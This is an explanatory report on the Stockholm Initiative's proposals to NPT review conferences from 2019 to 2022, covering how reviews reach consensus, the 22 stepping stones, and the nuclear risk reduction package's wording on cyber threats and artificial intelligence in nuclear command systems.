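# The Stockholm Initiative's Proposals on Emerging Technology and Nuclear Risk, 2019 to 2026

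## How NPT reviews work and why technology in nuclear command matters

The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament is a group of non-nuclear-weapon states, formed in 2019, that writes joint proposals for the review meetings of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Many of its proposals are long-standing disarmament goals, such as smaller arsenals and an end to nuclear testing. Since 2020 the group has also asked the states with nuclear weapons to deal with cyber threats, artificial intelligence (AI) and automation in the systems they would use to detect an attack and order a nuclear strike. Its papers are non-binding attempts to get wording into a text that every party to the treaty would accept, and few such attempts succeed.

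### The treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes its text online as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty is a bargain between nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines the first group as states that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons on (Article I), and all other parties promise not to acquire them (Article II). In return, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV), and each undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament (Article VI). Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and no article covers how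 nuclear-weapon states should command the weapons they still have.

### From working paper to final document

Article VIII provided for one conference, five years after the treaty entered into force, to review how it was working, and allowed a majority of the parties to call more at five-year intervals. They have done so ever since, though the pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022. A Preparatory Committee meets for two weeks in each of the three years before a conference, normally in Vienna, then Geneva, then New York. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) notes that much of this process rests on habit rather than written rules.

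A proposal usually starts as a working paper, which any party or group of parties may submit. Delegations discuss it first in the Preparatory Committee, whose debates fall into three thematic clusters, including one on disarmament. The first two sessions are each supposed to pass a factual summary to the next, and the third should "make every effort" to agree on recommendations for the conference. But delegations do not want to commit to wording so early. They have never agreed on recommendations, and by VCDNP's account no session had adopted even a factual summary since 2002. Instead, the chair of each session usually issues a summary as a working paper in their own name. If it includes a phrase from a group's paper, the chair thought the phrase worth recording, but no government has thereby accepted it.

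The review conference lasts four weeks. After several days of opening speeches, delegations split into three Main Committees. Proposals on nuclear weapons policy go to Main Committee I, which handles disarmament and security assurances (promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none). A smaller subsidiary body usually works alongside it on the next steps in disarmament. About a week into this work, the chairs circulate first drafts that draw on the whole debate and all the working papers. Delegations then negotiate over the drafts for another week or so. Several groups often ask for much the same thing, so a similarity between a working paper and a committee draft is weak evidence that the draft's language came from that paper.

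In theory, each of the three Main Committees adopts a report and the conference president combines them, but no committee has adopted a substantive report since 2000. Even delegations close to agreement on peaceful nuclear energy hold back while disarmament is unresolved. So the chairs forward their unagreed drafts, and the president spends the last week turning them into a single text. Some presidents have invited 15 to 25 states to negotiate the hard passages in parallel, which excluded states have criticised as opaque. The draft may go through several revisions before the president submits a final version on the last day.

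NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two UN disarmament officials, explains that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, a weaker standard than unanimity. A state can join a consensus while disliking much of the text, and can put its reservations on the record afterwards. Early review conferences applied this standard very loosely. According to *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the 1975 conference got its final document by letting national and group statements accompany it, and the 1985 conference openly noted a disagreement over a nuclear test ban. One scholar called the 1985 result a "bogus consensus".

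By custom, a single state can block a text, but the written rules permit a vote. Under rule 28 of the draft rules for 2026, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the president must defer any vote on substance for 48 hours and use the time to seek agreement. If that fails, two thirds of the states present and voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of all the states taking part. If 150 states attended and all voted, 100 could adopt a text over the objections of all five nuclear-weapon states.

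Nobody has ever used this option to adopt a decision. One reason is that bargaining normally runs to the final hours, leaving no time for a 48-hour pause. The more important reason is political. Most parties think a text adopted by vote would be weak, and Ebo and Prizeman add that an outcome the nuclear-weapon states reject would arguably be impossible to carry out, since those states are the ones that would have to disarm. Non-nuclear-weapon states have also blocked consensus.

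The president still has some leverage on the last day. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, points out that formally tabling a draft forces each delegation to accept it or object in public, and nobody wants to be seen as the only one blocking it. If the president declines to table the draft, as happened in 2026, it is harder to establish who opposed what. Even a public objection may not reveal every opponent. Writing about another forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Ebo and Prizeman observe that when one delegation breaks consensus, others who share its view can "hide behind" it.

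Diplomats treat adopted wording, unlike draft wording, as "agreed language" that they can reuse in later texts without negotiating it again, although Ebo and Prizeman report that some states now reject much of the older agreed language on nuclear disarmament as out of date. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 added no agreed language. The official reports for 2015 and 2022, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026), both record in the same words that the conference could not agree "despite intensive consultations".

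### What earlier conferences agreed

Anyone who wants to build on agreed language about disarmament therefore has to go back to 2000 and 2010. In 2000 the parties adopted by consensus a final document that both reviewed the past and set out a programme for the future, the only time they have done so since the process took its present form in 1995. The NPT Review Conference's *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (2000) records "deep concern" at the continuing possibility that states could use their nuclear weapons. Its best-known passage lists 13 practical steps for carrying out Article VI. The Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000) reproduces the list, which opens with the treaty banning nuclear tests. Other steps cover a moratorium on testing, a treaty to end production of the material for bombs, and reductions that states cannot reverse.

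In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan that reaffirmed the steps of 2000. They did not agree on a review of the past, which the president issued on his own responsibility. Action 5 of the plan is the most relevant to technology and nuclear risk. In it, the nuclear-weapon states "commit to accelerate concrete progress" on the 2000 steps, and the conference calls on them to engage promptly on seven matters (NPT Review Conference, 2010). Item (d) is to discuss policies that could prevent the use of nuclear weapons and lessen the danger of nuclear war. Item (e) is to consider the interest of other states in lowering the readiness of nuclear forces. Item (f) reads in full: "Reduce the risk of accidental use of nuclear weapons".

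Item (f) of Action 5 provides a limited basis for raising technology in nuclear command. Most readings of "accidental" would cover a launch on a false alarm, but item (f) leaves out a launch by a hacker or a rogue officer, which is usually called unauthorised use. Action 5 names no technology and does not specify who or what should decide to fire. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (Williams, 2024) notes that the parties also disagree about how far such past commitments bind them. The Stockholm Initiative holds that the commitments of 2000 and 2010 remain valid, and presents its own proposals as a way of carrying them out.

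Much of what the group proposes on technology is called risk reduction, which means lowering the chance that anyone uses a nuclear weapon, on purpose or by mistake, while such weapons exist. It differs from disarmament, which means getting rid of the weapons.

States agree on little beyond that. Opatowski's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a UNIDIR review of a decade of official papers and statements, found no common understanding of what the term covers. She describes risk reduction as neither a precondition of disarmament nor a replacement for it. Egypt, Iran and South Africa are among the states that have publicly expressed concern that it will become a replacement. The Stockholm Initiative's *A Nuclear Risk Reduction Package* (2021) addresses that concern in its first paragraph, which says the risks will persist as long as the weapons do. *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), by the five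 nuclear-weapon states (the P5), instead emphasizes preventing armed conflict between nuclear powers and "strategic stability and predictability", both of which concern relations among the five.

Opatowski's survey shows the same split over military operations. The P5 and some other nuclear-armed states mention de-targeting most, which means not keeping missiles aimed at another country. Non-nuclear-weapon states more often raise the security of command systems and de-alerting, which lengthens the time a force needs before it can fire. The calls to secure command systems therefore come largely from governments that have no such systems and cannot inspect those of other states.

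### Nuclear command and the minutes available

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to manage its nuclear forces. *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024), a study for the European Leadership Network think tank, notes that NC3 may involve hundreds or thousands of people and that each nuclear-armed state arranges it differently. In each of these states, the system has three tasks: detecting an attack, deciding what to do, and sending the order.

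Detection already depends on automation, because satellites and radars produce more signals than people could sort unaided. An intruder in the warning network could create a false alert or hide a real attack. AI might help detection by combining data from many sensors and finding patterns sooner. Williams and Jessica Cox have suggested that it could also help leaders understand events in a crisis. But AI could misinterpret signals unlike those in its training data, and there is little real data on nuclear attacks to train it on.

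A leader making the decision needs advisers, information and some assurance that both are genuine. A cyberattack can cut the leader off from them, and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images) can supply false evidence. AI could advise the leader by ranking the options or predicting how an adversary will respond. Alexandra Bell, then a US State Department official, warned in March 2023 that military AI could "change how states make decisions in crisis or conflict". Full automation would remove the leader from the process. Bianco and Paul write that some states may have automated retaliation systems, which an attack on NC3 could set off by mistake.

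The order then has to reach the forces, and they have to be sure it is real. In Britain, for example, an authenticated message must get from the national command authority to a submarine. Automated equipment relays and checks such messages, and AI could help route them around damaged links or detect an intruder. Cyber interference is the more obvious danger at this stage. Bianco and Paul regard communications as the greatest vulnerability in a nuclear posture. Even without a successful attack, a government that fears losing its communication links may feel pressed to fire while it still can.

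Their catalogue lists things that could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely each is. Its main argument is that the technologies are worse in combination than studying each alone would suggest. For example, an AI system might turn corrupted sensor data into a clean, confident summary for the leader. Entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or their support systems, is another source of risk. Williams cites James Acton's work on satellites that serve both kinds of forces, where a cyberattack meant to hamper a conventional campaign could look to the other side like the start of a nuclear one.

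The shortage of time makes all this dangerous. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If detecting and confirming the launch takes five minutes, and assessing it and briefing the leader takes another five, 20 minutes remain. Sending the order and launching missiles from their silos might take ten more, so a leader who wants to fire before the incoming warheads land has about ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which on the same assumptions leaves no time to decide. These are round figures, since governments keep the real timings secret, but any plausible figures would still leave a leader minutes at most.

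The pressure to decide quickly is greatest for a state that fears losing its land-based missiles or its leadership in a first strike. Britain faces less pressure because its whole nuclear force is on submarines, and a submarine hidden at sea can retaliate days later. For a state under more pressure, AI that shortens the assessment from five minutes to one gives the leader four more minutes to think, which is a serious argument for using it. But the leader then relies on a judgement that nobody has had time to check. Requiring a human to take the final decision would not solve this problem, because a person could comply by approving, within minutes, whatever the warning system reported. States differ on whether the wording of such a rule should also cover detection and assessment.

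## The group's founding and the 22 stepping stones, 2019 to 2020

The Stockholm Initiative grew out of a Swedish working paper for the Preparatory Committee that met in New York from 29 April to 10 May 2019, the last before the 2020 review conference. *Unlocking disarmament diplomacy through a “stepping stone” approach* (2019) reviewed the long-standing disarmament goals, such as bringing the test-ban treaty into force and ending production of the material for bombs. Sweden called each of them "extremely worthwhile" but thought few were ready for action by 2020. Some states believed these steps would weaken their security too much at a time of low trust, and the practical groundwork was missing. Sweden therefore proposed smaller measures that governments could take sooner, and called them stepping stones.

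Sweden developed the stepping stones approach with the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank. Paul Ingram, its director at the time, recounts the origin in *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (2021). Between 2016 and 2018 he spoke at German-run events on negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them. Most of these promises have exceptions. Ingram wanted the nuclear-weapon states to narrow the exceptions without waiting for a treaty, and came to think the same method would suit other disarmament goals. Swedish officials invited him to Stockholm in early 2018, and they developed the approach together.

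Foreign Minister Margot Wallström presented it to the Preparatory Committee on 30 April, and New Zealand spoke in support. In the session as a whole, however, several nuclear-weapon states and some of their allies objected to wording that most parties wanted, and the committee sent the conference no agreed recommendations, according to *NPT Meeting Looks to 2020 Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019).

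### The Stockholm meeting

On 11 June 2019 Wallström hosted ministers and senior officials from 16 non-nuclear-weapon states: Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia, Finland, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Taheran (2019), in *Officials Urge Disarmament ‘Stepping Stones’*, classed seven of them as relying on US nuclear forces to deter attacks: Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Spain. The other nine did not, and some of them supported the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which every nuclear-armed state has refused to join.

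The mix of members was deliberate. Ann Linde, who succeeded Wallström as foreign minister, argued in *Swedish Initiative Aims to Strengthen the NPT* (2020) that the members' different regions and security policies gave the group credibility, because they had to bridge their own differences before asking others to do so. Wording that both a government under American nuclear protection and a government that wanted a ban could accept had some chance in a conference of 191 parties, though it was likely to be mild.

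Paul and Ingram (2023) write in *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads* that the group also stood out for working at the level of foreign ministers and for using the stepping stones approach. Ingram calls it the first such group in a generation to meet regularly at that level on nuclear disarmament. Japan's foreign minister brought a delegation of 38 officials to Stockholm, according to BASIC's *Stockholm Syndrome*, but Canada's, Chrystia Freeland, did not attend. The Rideau Institute's *FM Freeland’s disarmament no-show and latest on Iran-USA confrontation* criticised her absence.

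The declaration of the Stockholm Ministerial Meeting (2019) promised an "ambitious yet realistic" approach. The ministers wanted the 2020 conference to identify stepping stones for carrying out Article VI, building on the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. They listed the subjects they had discussed, including nuclear doctrine, transparency, the risk of nuclear use and ways to verify disarmament. Only one sentence mentioned technology, in a reference to new weapon capabilities "spurred on by new technology". The declaration did not mention cyber threats or command systems, although Sweden had raised both in April.

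### Doubts about another group

NPT diplomacy already had several groups of this kind. The New Agenda Coalition, to which Sweden had belonged, helped secure the 13 steps of 2000. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which 12 governments set up in 2010, worked on more technical questions. In its article *High-level meeting in Stockholm injects life into the NPT nuclear disarmament commitments* (2019), PNND, a network of parliamentarians, welcomed the Swedish approach but traced its ideas to both groups.

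BASIC's *Foreign Minister of Sweden, Margot Wallström, launches ‘Stepping Stones’ Approach* records scepticism at the launch, a side event on 29 April. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, warned against reinventing the wheel while there was "unfinished business" and wanted an analysis of what was blocking the existing measures. Douglas Roche feared that focusing on tiny steps would lower ambitions for a world without nuclear weapons. John Gower, a retired British rear admiral who had worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, replied that the method was well established in the NPT, since the 13 steps and the 64-point action plan were themselves lists of smaller objectives.

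Some supporters of the TPNW saw the new group as a distraction from their treaty, which did not yet have enough ratifications to enter into force. Others complained that its proposals were old. After the Stockholm meeting, Sanders-Zakre wrote in *Brave Political Leadership on Disarmament*, a piece for Nuclear Watch New Mexico, that "none of these steps are bad, but none of them are new either." She noted that the ministers had praised an extension of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, without calling on the two governments to agree to one.

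Linde answered that the group would complement the others rather than replace them. She did not claim that its agenda was new, and described the method as breaking long-standing items "into more digestible parts". The critics and the Swedish government therefore agreed that most of the agenda was not new. Technology was a partial exception, because Action 5 of the 2010 plan covered accidental use without naming any technology. A call to deal with cyber threats to nuclear command would add to the agreed language if the parties adopted it.

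### The Berlin declaration

The ministers met again in Berlin on 25 February 2020, shortly before the NPT's fiftieth anniversary. Their declaration, which the German Federal Foreign Office published in *The NPT at 50* (2020), lists 15 states. It omits Ethiopia, which Sweden and BASIC continued to count as a member. The ministers named three disturbing trends: the unravelling of arms control, growing tension between states, and "risks arising from new and emerging weapon technologies". They went further than in Stockholm by directly encouraging the United States and Russia to extend New START.

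An annex set out 22 actions, which became known as the stepping stones. The group submitted them to the NPT Review Conference in a working paper dated 12 March 2020, *Stepping stones for advancing nuclear disarmament*. The version printed for the session planned for January 2022 lists the same 15 sponsors and 19 more supporting states, including Azerbaijan and Uruguay. None of these 34 states is a nuclear-weapon state.

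The actions stand in the annex as an unnumbered list. They fall into six kinds.

| Kind | Actions | What the group asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Role of nuclear weapons | 5 | Acknowledge that nuclear weapons must never be used again; reduce their role in doctrine; discuss doctrine with other states; tighten negative security assurances; support nuclear-weapon-free zones |
| Arsenals and arms control | 3 | Extend New START; reduce arsenals; hold talks on strategic stability |
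| Nuclear risk | 3 | Hold a structured dialogue on risks; improve crisis communication; reverse entanglement |
| Testing, bomb material and verification | 4 | Keep the halt on testing; stop producing bomb material; unblock talks on a treaty to ban its production; develop ways to verify disarmament |
| Reporting and review | 4 | Report on arsenals and modernisation; use a standard format; submit reports before the 2020 conference; improve the review process |
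| People | 3 | Involve young people; visit communities affected by nuclear weapons; ensure that women take full part |

Thirteen of the 22 stepping stones are actions for states that have nuclear weapons. The other nine are for all states or all NPT parties, so the sponsors could start on some of them in their own countries.

Several of the actions are large. The ministers asked nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals, without breaking that goal into stages. They also asked all states to work harder to bring the test-ban treaty into force, which Sweden had said in 2019 appeared out of reach. Ingram describes the annex as a list of policy areas in which governments could develop stepping stones. That description fits much of the annex better than the group's own phrase, "short-term, achievable and meaningful actions".

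The ministers also left out two options that Sweden's 2019 paper had invited nuclear-weapon states to consider: promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or declaring that the weapons' sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack. The Berlin list has only a general request to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. The group's membership probably explains the omission. Ingram recalls that Japan, a member, opposed a change of this kind when the Obama administration considered it, because it feared weakening the protection it received.

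### The dialogue on nuclear risks

The ministers addressed technology in nuclear command in one action, the ninth on the list. It calls for a "structured dialogue to assess, minimize and address nuclear risks" between nuclear-weapon states and "Nuclear Possessor States". The annex does not define the second term, which usually means India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The term avoids calling them nuclear-weapon states, a title that Article IX of the NPT reserves for five countries. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so a review conference has little influence over any of them. But a false alarm in South Asia could also start a nuclear war, and a dialogue among only the five nuclear-weapon states would not cover that risk.

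The ministers wanted the dialogue to include measures for preventing crises and "extending decision-times in crisis". They also wanted it to cover ways to "minimise potential vulnerabilities emerging from disruptive technologies and cyber threats", and gave command and control as an example. Because the main request was for talks, a government that attended regularly but changed nothing could still say it had done much of what the group asked.

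The request for longer decision times addresses the problem that a leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning. In 2019 Sweden had suggested two ways to give leaders more time. The first was to give up launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming warheads land. Sweden acknowledged the main objection, that rivals who had taken their forces off alert might rush to ready them early in a crisis for fear of being struck first, but it countered that forces on high alert could launch through misperception. The second was for governments to agree beforehand how to interpret particular military moves, so that each could read the other's signals faster. The Berlin text keeps the aim of longer decision times but omits both methods and the argument about alert levels, and it sets no target in minutes.

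The language on technology also became less detailed. In 2019 Sweden had named hypersonic glide vehicles, "autonomous platforms and artificial intelligence" as potentially destabilising. It gave priority to cyber threats to command and control, because it considered their effects highly significant and poorly understood, and proposed "agreements and best practices" to avoid undermining command systems. In Berlin the ministers kept the reference to cyber threats and replaced the list of other technologies with the word "disruptive", which can cover AI but does not name it. They also dropped the proposal for agreements and best practices.

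The word "vulnerabilities" describes an intruder planting a false alert in a warning network better than it describes a government installing AI in its own warning system to improve it. Such a government could cite the Berlin text in its favour, since software that assesses alerts faster would extend decision times.

The ministers did not mention human control. The action does not require a person to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, or forbid states from automating any part of the process or attacking another state's command systems. It also has no deadline, although elsewhere in the annex the ministers asked each nuclear-weapon state to submit its implementation report before the 2020 conference.

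The group could have considered AI important and still left these gaps, because the list was meant to win broad support quickly and demanding a prohibition would have made that harder. Ingram's own sample proposals of 2021 are bolder. He lists machine learning among the technologies that endanger stability and suggests agreements not to target nuclear command facilities, though he admits such ideas are "challenging" while rivals keep looking for an advantage.

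### Crisis communication and entanglement

The tenth action is for nuclear-weapon states to "improve or establish crisis communication and protocol among each other", for example through hotlines and risk reduction centres. Including "protocol" is useful because a hotline helps little unless both sides have agreed who answers it and how to confirm that a message is genuine. Sweden had called the search for "unambiguous and credible messaging" perhaps one of the most urgent challenges in reducing nuclear risk. If a software fault or an intrusion causes a warning system to raise an alarm, calling the other capital may be the quickest independent check. But the annex does not call for hotlines that can withstand a cyberattack or detect a fabricated voice, and this action leaves out the possessor states. India and Pakistan, or the United States and North Korea, would have to take up crisis communication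 under the general dialogue.

The wording on entanglement is the firmest of the three. The ministers asked nuclear-weapon states to address and reverse the "increasing entanglement" of their conventional and nuclear systems. They assumed that entanglement was growing and should be reduced, whereas in the ninth action they left participants to assess the risks themselves.

Sweden had warned in its 2019 paper that an attack on shared command facilities could look like an attempt to knock out a state's nuclear forces. Cruise missiles raise a similar problem because one in flight may carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Ingram notes that Sweden and Switzerland had for some years led discussions at the UN about the danger of nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The Berlin text refers to "systems" without saying whether that means missiles, satellites or computer networks. The term is broad enough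 to cover a cyberattack on a shared network, but it also leaves each government free to decide which of its systems are entangled. Separating nuclear from conventional systems could mean paying for a second set of satellites or giving up a type of missile.

### How small steps are supposed to work

BASIC's theory of stepping stones explains why the request for a dialogue is so modest. *Stepping Stones to Disarmament* sets conditions for a good stepping stone. It should move towards disarmament, but a state must be able to take it without significantly changing its strategic position towards a rival or waiting for relations to improve. States may act alone or together, with or without a formal agreement. Much of a step's value is in signalling that more will follow. Talks on nuclear risks meet all these conditions, but reversing entanglement probably does not, at least for a state whose main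 weapons and satellites serve both nuclear and conventional purposes.

At a UN side event in October 2019, Rüdiger Bohn, a German disarmament official, gave the example of a treaty to end production of bomb material. He said that although negotiations had not begun, experts could already work out how the treaty would operate, so that diplomats would have a design ready when talks opened. UNODA's *Preparing for the NPT RevCon 2020* (2019) summarises the event.

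The United States also launched an initiative in 2019, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, based on the view that international relations had to improve before disarmament could advance. Ingram, by contrast, thought small disarmament steps could themselves improve relations. The American initiative's membership overlapped with the Stockholm group's. In Arms Control Today's *Can Disarmament Be Revived* (2021), Linde credited the American initiative with including nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and said the Stockholm group differed in proposing concrete short-term steps.

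Ingram describes the approach as a cycle of five stages. States first discuss the future they want. They then study the current situation, including why some governments rely on nuclear weapons. Next they make modest proposals and invite the nuclear-weapon states to rewrite them. The nuclear-weapon states act on some of these, and everyone reviews the results and begins again. Ingram uses an analogy from ecology to explain why modest action might matter. A ball in a valley rolls back after one weak push, but several pushes in quick succession can get it over the ridge. By this reasoning, a single stepping stone may achieve little, and progress depends on taking several, probably in different areas.

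The main objection is that the nuclear-weapon states can take the small steps, or merely discuss them, and so put off the large ones they have already promised. Acheson (2019) made this argument during the Preparatory Committee in *Moving the nuclear football, from 1946 to 2019*, citing the states' record. These states did not fulfil the commitments of 1995 and accepted 13 new steps in 2000. They left many of those undone and accepted further actions in 2010. By 2015 they were calling past commitments aspirational. Acheson, who edits a newsletter on NPT meetings, described "stepping stones" as the latest name for the same unkept promises, after "step-by-step", "building blocks" and "the progressive approach".

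Ingram grants much of this. He sees good reasons to believe that the nuclear-weapon states have at times acted in bad faith, and says that the agreed agenda has lacked implementation rather than ambition. But he argues that only the nuclear-weapon states can dismantle their weapons, and that pressure from other states makes them more defensive. Shaming works only on people who accept that they have done wrong, and governments that believe in nuclear deterrence do not. He adds that states can take the group's approach and also support the TPNW, as some of its members did.

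This is a reasonable case against relying on pressure, but a weaker case for expecting small steps to lead to large ones. Ingram holds that such change is unpredictable and that participants should not be attached to particular outcomes. If so, it is hard to say what would persuade a supporter that the nuclear-weapon states were stalling. At the end of 2021 Ingram wrote that it was "too early to point to any concrete successes". In 2019 Sweden had proposed, as a safeguard, a follow-up process that would start soon after the review conference and hold states to what they had agreed. In Berlin the ministers reduced this to a request that all states commit to "enhancing the NPT review cycle".

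## The nuclear risk reduction package, 2021 to 2022

Three of the Stockholm Initiative's 22 stepping stones dealt with nuclear risk. When its ministers met in Amman on 6 January 2021, they called on the nuclear-weapon states to "address and reduce nuclear risks" and adopted a roadmap for winning over other governments before the review conference. Later that year the group expanded its proposals on nuclear risk into a separate working paper, *A nuclear risk reduction package*, with Switzerland leading the drafting.

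Sweden's disarmament ambassador, Ann-Sofie Nilsson, explained the choice of subject at a webinar on 31 May 2021, which VCDNP's *Nuclear Risk Reduction and the Tenth NPT Review Conference* (2021) summarises. Many groups of states, including the P5, already had risk reduction on their agendas, so it seemed the conference could make real progress on it. Switzerland had also worked on risk reduction before, in the De-Alerting Coalition, whose members want nuclear forces to stand at lower readiness, and by supporting studies of past cases in which states nearly used nuclear weapons.

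### Three versions, from 20 supporters to 31

The Stockholm Initiative circulated the first version of the paper on 11 May 2021 with 20 supporting states. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, dates the official conference document, WP.9, to 14 May. The supporters were the group's 16 members and four NATO states, Belgium, Denmark, Iceland and Luxembourg. In July the Stockholm Initiative reissued the paper with Australia as the twenty-first supporter.

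The pandemic then delayed the conference from August 2021 to January 2022, and again to August 2022, which gave the sponsors another year to gather supporters. They had 25 by about February 2022, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Arms control and disarmament are currently going through a turbulent period*, which calls the package the "Swiss proposal".

On 12 August 2022, in the second week of the conference, the Stockholm Initiative submitted a revised version (WP.9/Rev.1) with 31 supporters. Ten had joined since July 2021: Albania, Bolivia, Greece, Moldova, North Macedonia, Palau, the Philippines, Slovenia, Thailand and Uruguay. Bolivia, Palau, the Philippines, Thailand and Uruguay were parties to the TPNW, so support had spread well beyond NATO. But the 31 supporters included no nuclear-weapon state and made up only about one in six NPT parties. They were also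 slightly fewer than the 34 states that backed the stepping stones.

The July version differs from the May version only in the addition of Australia. In August 2022 the group made small edits, including one to the passage on AI. In 2021 that passage ended with a separate sentence, "Consider how certain technologies may lessen risks", followed by a reference to the security environment. In 2022 the group folded it into the sentence before, as "including consideration of how certain technologies may lessen risks". The change was probably grammatical, since the old sentence was an instruction in the middle of a list of topics, although the new wording, read literally, makes studying the benefits of technology one of the steps against its dangers.

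The group also left outdated passages unchanged, so the revision served mainly to add supporters. On 3 January 2022 the P5 had jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The revised paper still proposes developing a commitment from the 1985 American and Soviet statement, where that phrase originated, and mentions neither the P5 statement nor Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Reopening the text could have been awkward because the members disagreed about the war. Paul and Ingram report that Ethiopia, Indonesia and Kazakhstan did not join the group's opening statement in August, which condemned the invasion. All three remained listed as supporters of the package.

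### What the package contains

The group urged the conference to adopt a package with three components: declaratory language, commitments by the nuclear-weapon states and all other parties, and a decision to set up a follow-up process. It arranged its proposals under five headings.

The package opens with declaratory language in which the conference would express deep concern that states could use nuclear weapons and reaffirm the nuclear-weapon states' "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The conference would also acknowledge that reducing the risk of use is a "necessary interim measure" and that it is in humanity's interest that nuclear weapons are never used again.

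Heather Williams pointed out at the webinar that this part, like the Berlin list, leaves out no-first-use and sole-purpose pledges. According to No Nukes (2021), a Dutch campaign website, Reto Wollenmann of the Swiss foreign ministry called the omission a compromise between members for and against nuclear deterrence. Also on the panel, the British ambassador, Aidan Liddle, did not regard no-first-use as a risk reduction measure. María Antonieta Jáquez Huacuja, a Mexican diplomat, thought that states that had rejected nuclear weapons might find such a pledge too modest.

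The next heading is "Renewed commitment by the nuclear-weapon States", but the verbs under it are mild. The conference would encourage these states to take "all necessary measures" against risk, welcome their reporting, and encourage them to carry out their disarmament promises. It would "call on" them only once, to continue and expand their dialogue on strategic stability and make risk reduction a standard item in it. By itself, this wording would have bound the five states to less than Action 5 of the 2010 plan, in which they made a commitment themselves. But the group meant the new wording to add to the old commitments, since it reproduced Action 5 in full in a footnote and asked the conference to reaffirm the 2010 plan.

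Most of the detail is in paragraph 8(d), which encourages the five to do further work together, for example in a working group. It lists four sets of topics, two of which concern technology. Of the other two, one covers nuclear doctrine, including legally binding negative security assurances, a commitment not to develop or deploy certain categories of weapon, and "reducing the operational status of nuclear weapons". Alert levels had been in Sweden's 2019 paper but not in the Berlin list, and they returned here as a subject for talks. The other set covers accidents and misunderstandings, for which the group suggested hotlines, joint data centres and contacts between armed forces. The group specified that hotlines should use "robust and trusted" technology, which the Berlin list had not required, but did not say what threats they should withstand.

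The group then asked all parties to take part in confidence-building, support existing arms control agreements and foster dialogue to ease tensions. Jáquez Huacuja urged caution about these requests, although they are general enough for almost any government to accept. She argued that the NPT already treats its parties unequally and that further obligations for the states without nuclear weapons would increase mistrust.

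Under research and education, the group proposed teaching about nuclear risks, more study of how those risks relate to military doctrine, and possibly a high-level international conference. Williams doubted that the review conference would adopt the language on education.

### The passages on technology

The package was the first of the group's joint proposals to name artificial intelligence. In paragraph 8(d)(iii), the group encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to work on "steps to reduce the likelihood of new technologies" creating nuclear risks or worsening existing ones. It singled out delivery systems (the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads) and the "digital realm", which it explained in brackets as "cyber, artificial intelligence, machine learning".

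The paragraph does not specify any steps, so they could range from a ban on AI in launch decisions to an annual exchange of views among officials. The five could comply just by meeting, as with the dialogue proposed in Berlin, because 8(d) as a whole only encourages "further work".

The group proposed that the five also consider how certain technologies might reduce risks and improve the security environment. It gave no examples and no test for telling helpful uses from dangerous ones, so a government that wanted AI in its warning system could cite the clause in its favour, as it could the Berlin request for longer decision times. But the clause probably made the proposal more acceptable, since states that were modernising their command systems had little reason to join talks about new technology only as a threat.

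In paragraph 8(d)(iv), the group asks the five to examine how developments in "defensive and offensive systems" affect nuclear risk. The examples are new delivery vehicles and long-range systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The paragraph also covers counterspace capabilities, which are means of jamming, blinding or destroying satellites. These are relevant to entanglement because some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Unlike 8(d)(iii), which mentions steps, 8(d)(iv) refers only to "impacts". The group did not propose that anyone refrain from testing or using weapons against satellites.

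Paragraph 10(b)(iii), the last passage on technology, encourages all states to research how emerging technologies, including "cyber offensive capabilities" and AI, affect nuclear risk. By adding "offensive", the group brought in the cyber weapons that states build themselves, including some states without nuclear weapons. This was the only technology request that the sponsors could start on at home. Their researchers would have had to work largely without access to real command systems, which limits what such studies can establish.

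AI was a gain over Berlin, but the group gave up some things in exchange.

| Subject | Stepping stones, 2020 | Package, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Not named, though "disruptive technologies" can cover it | Named as a subject for talks and research |
| Cyber threats | Named, with command and control as an example | Named, without command and control |
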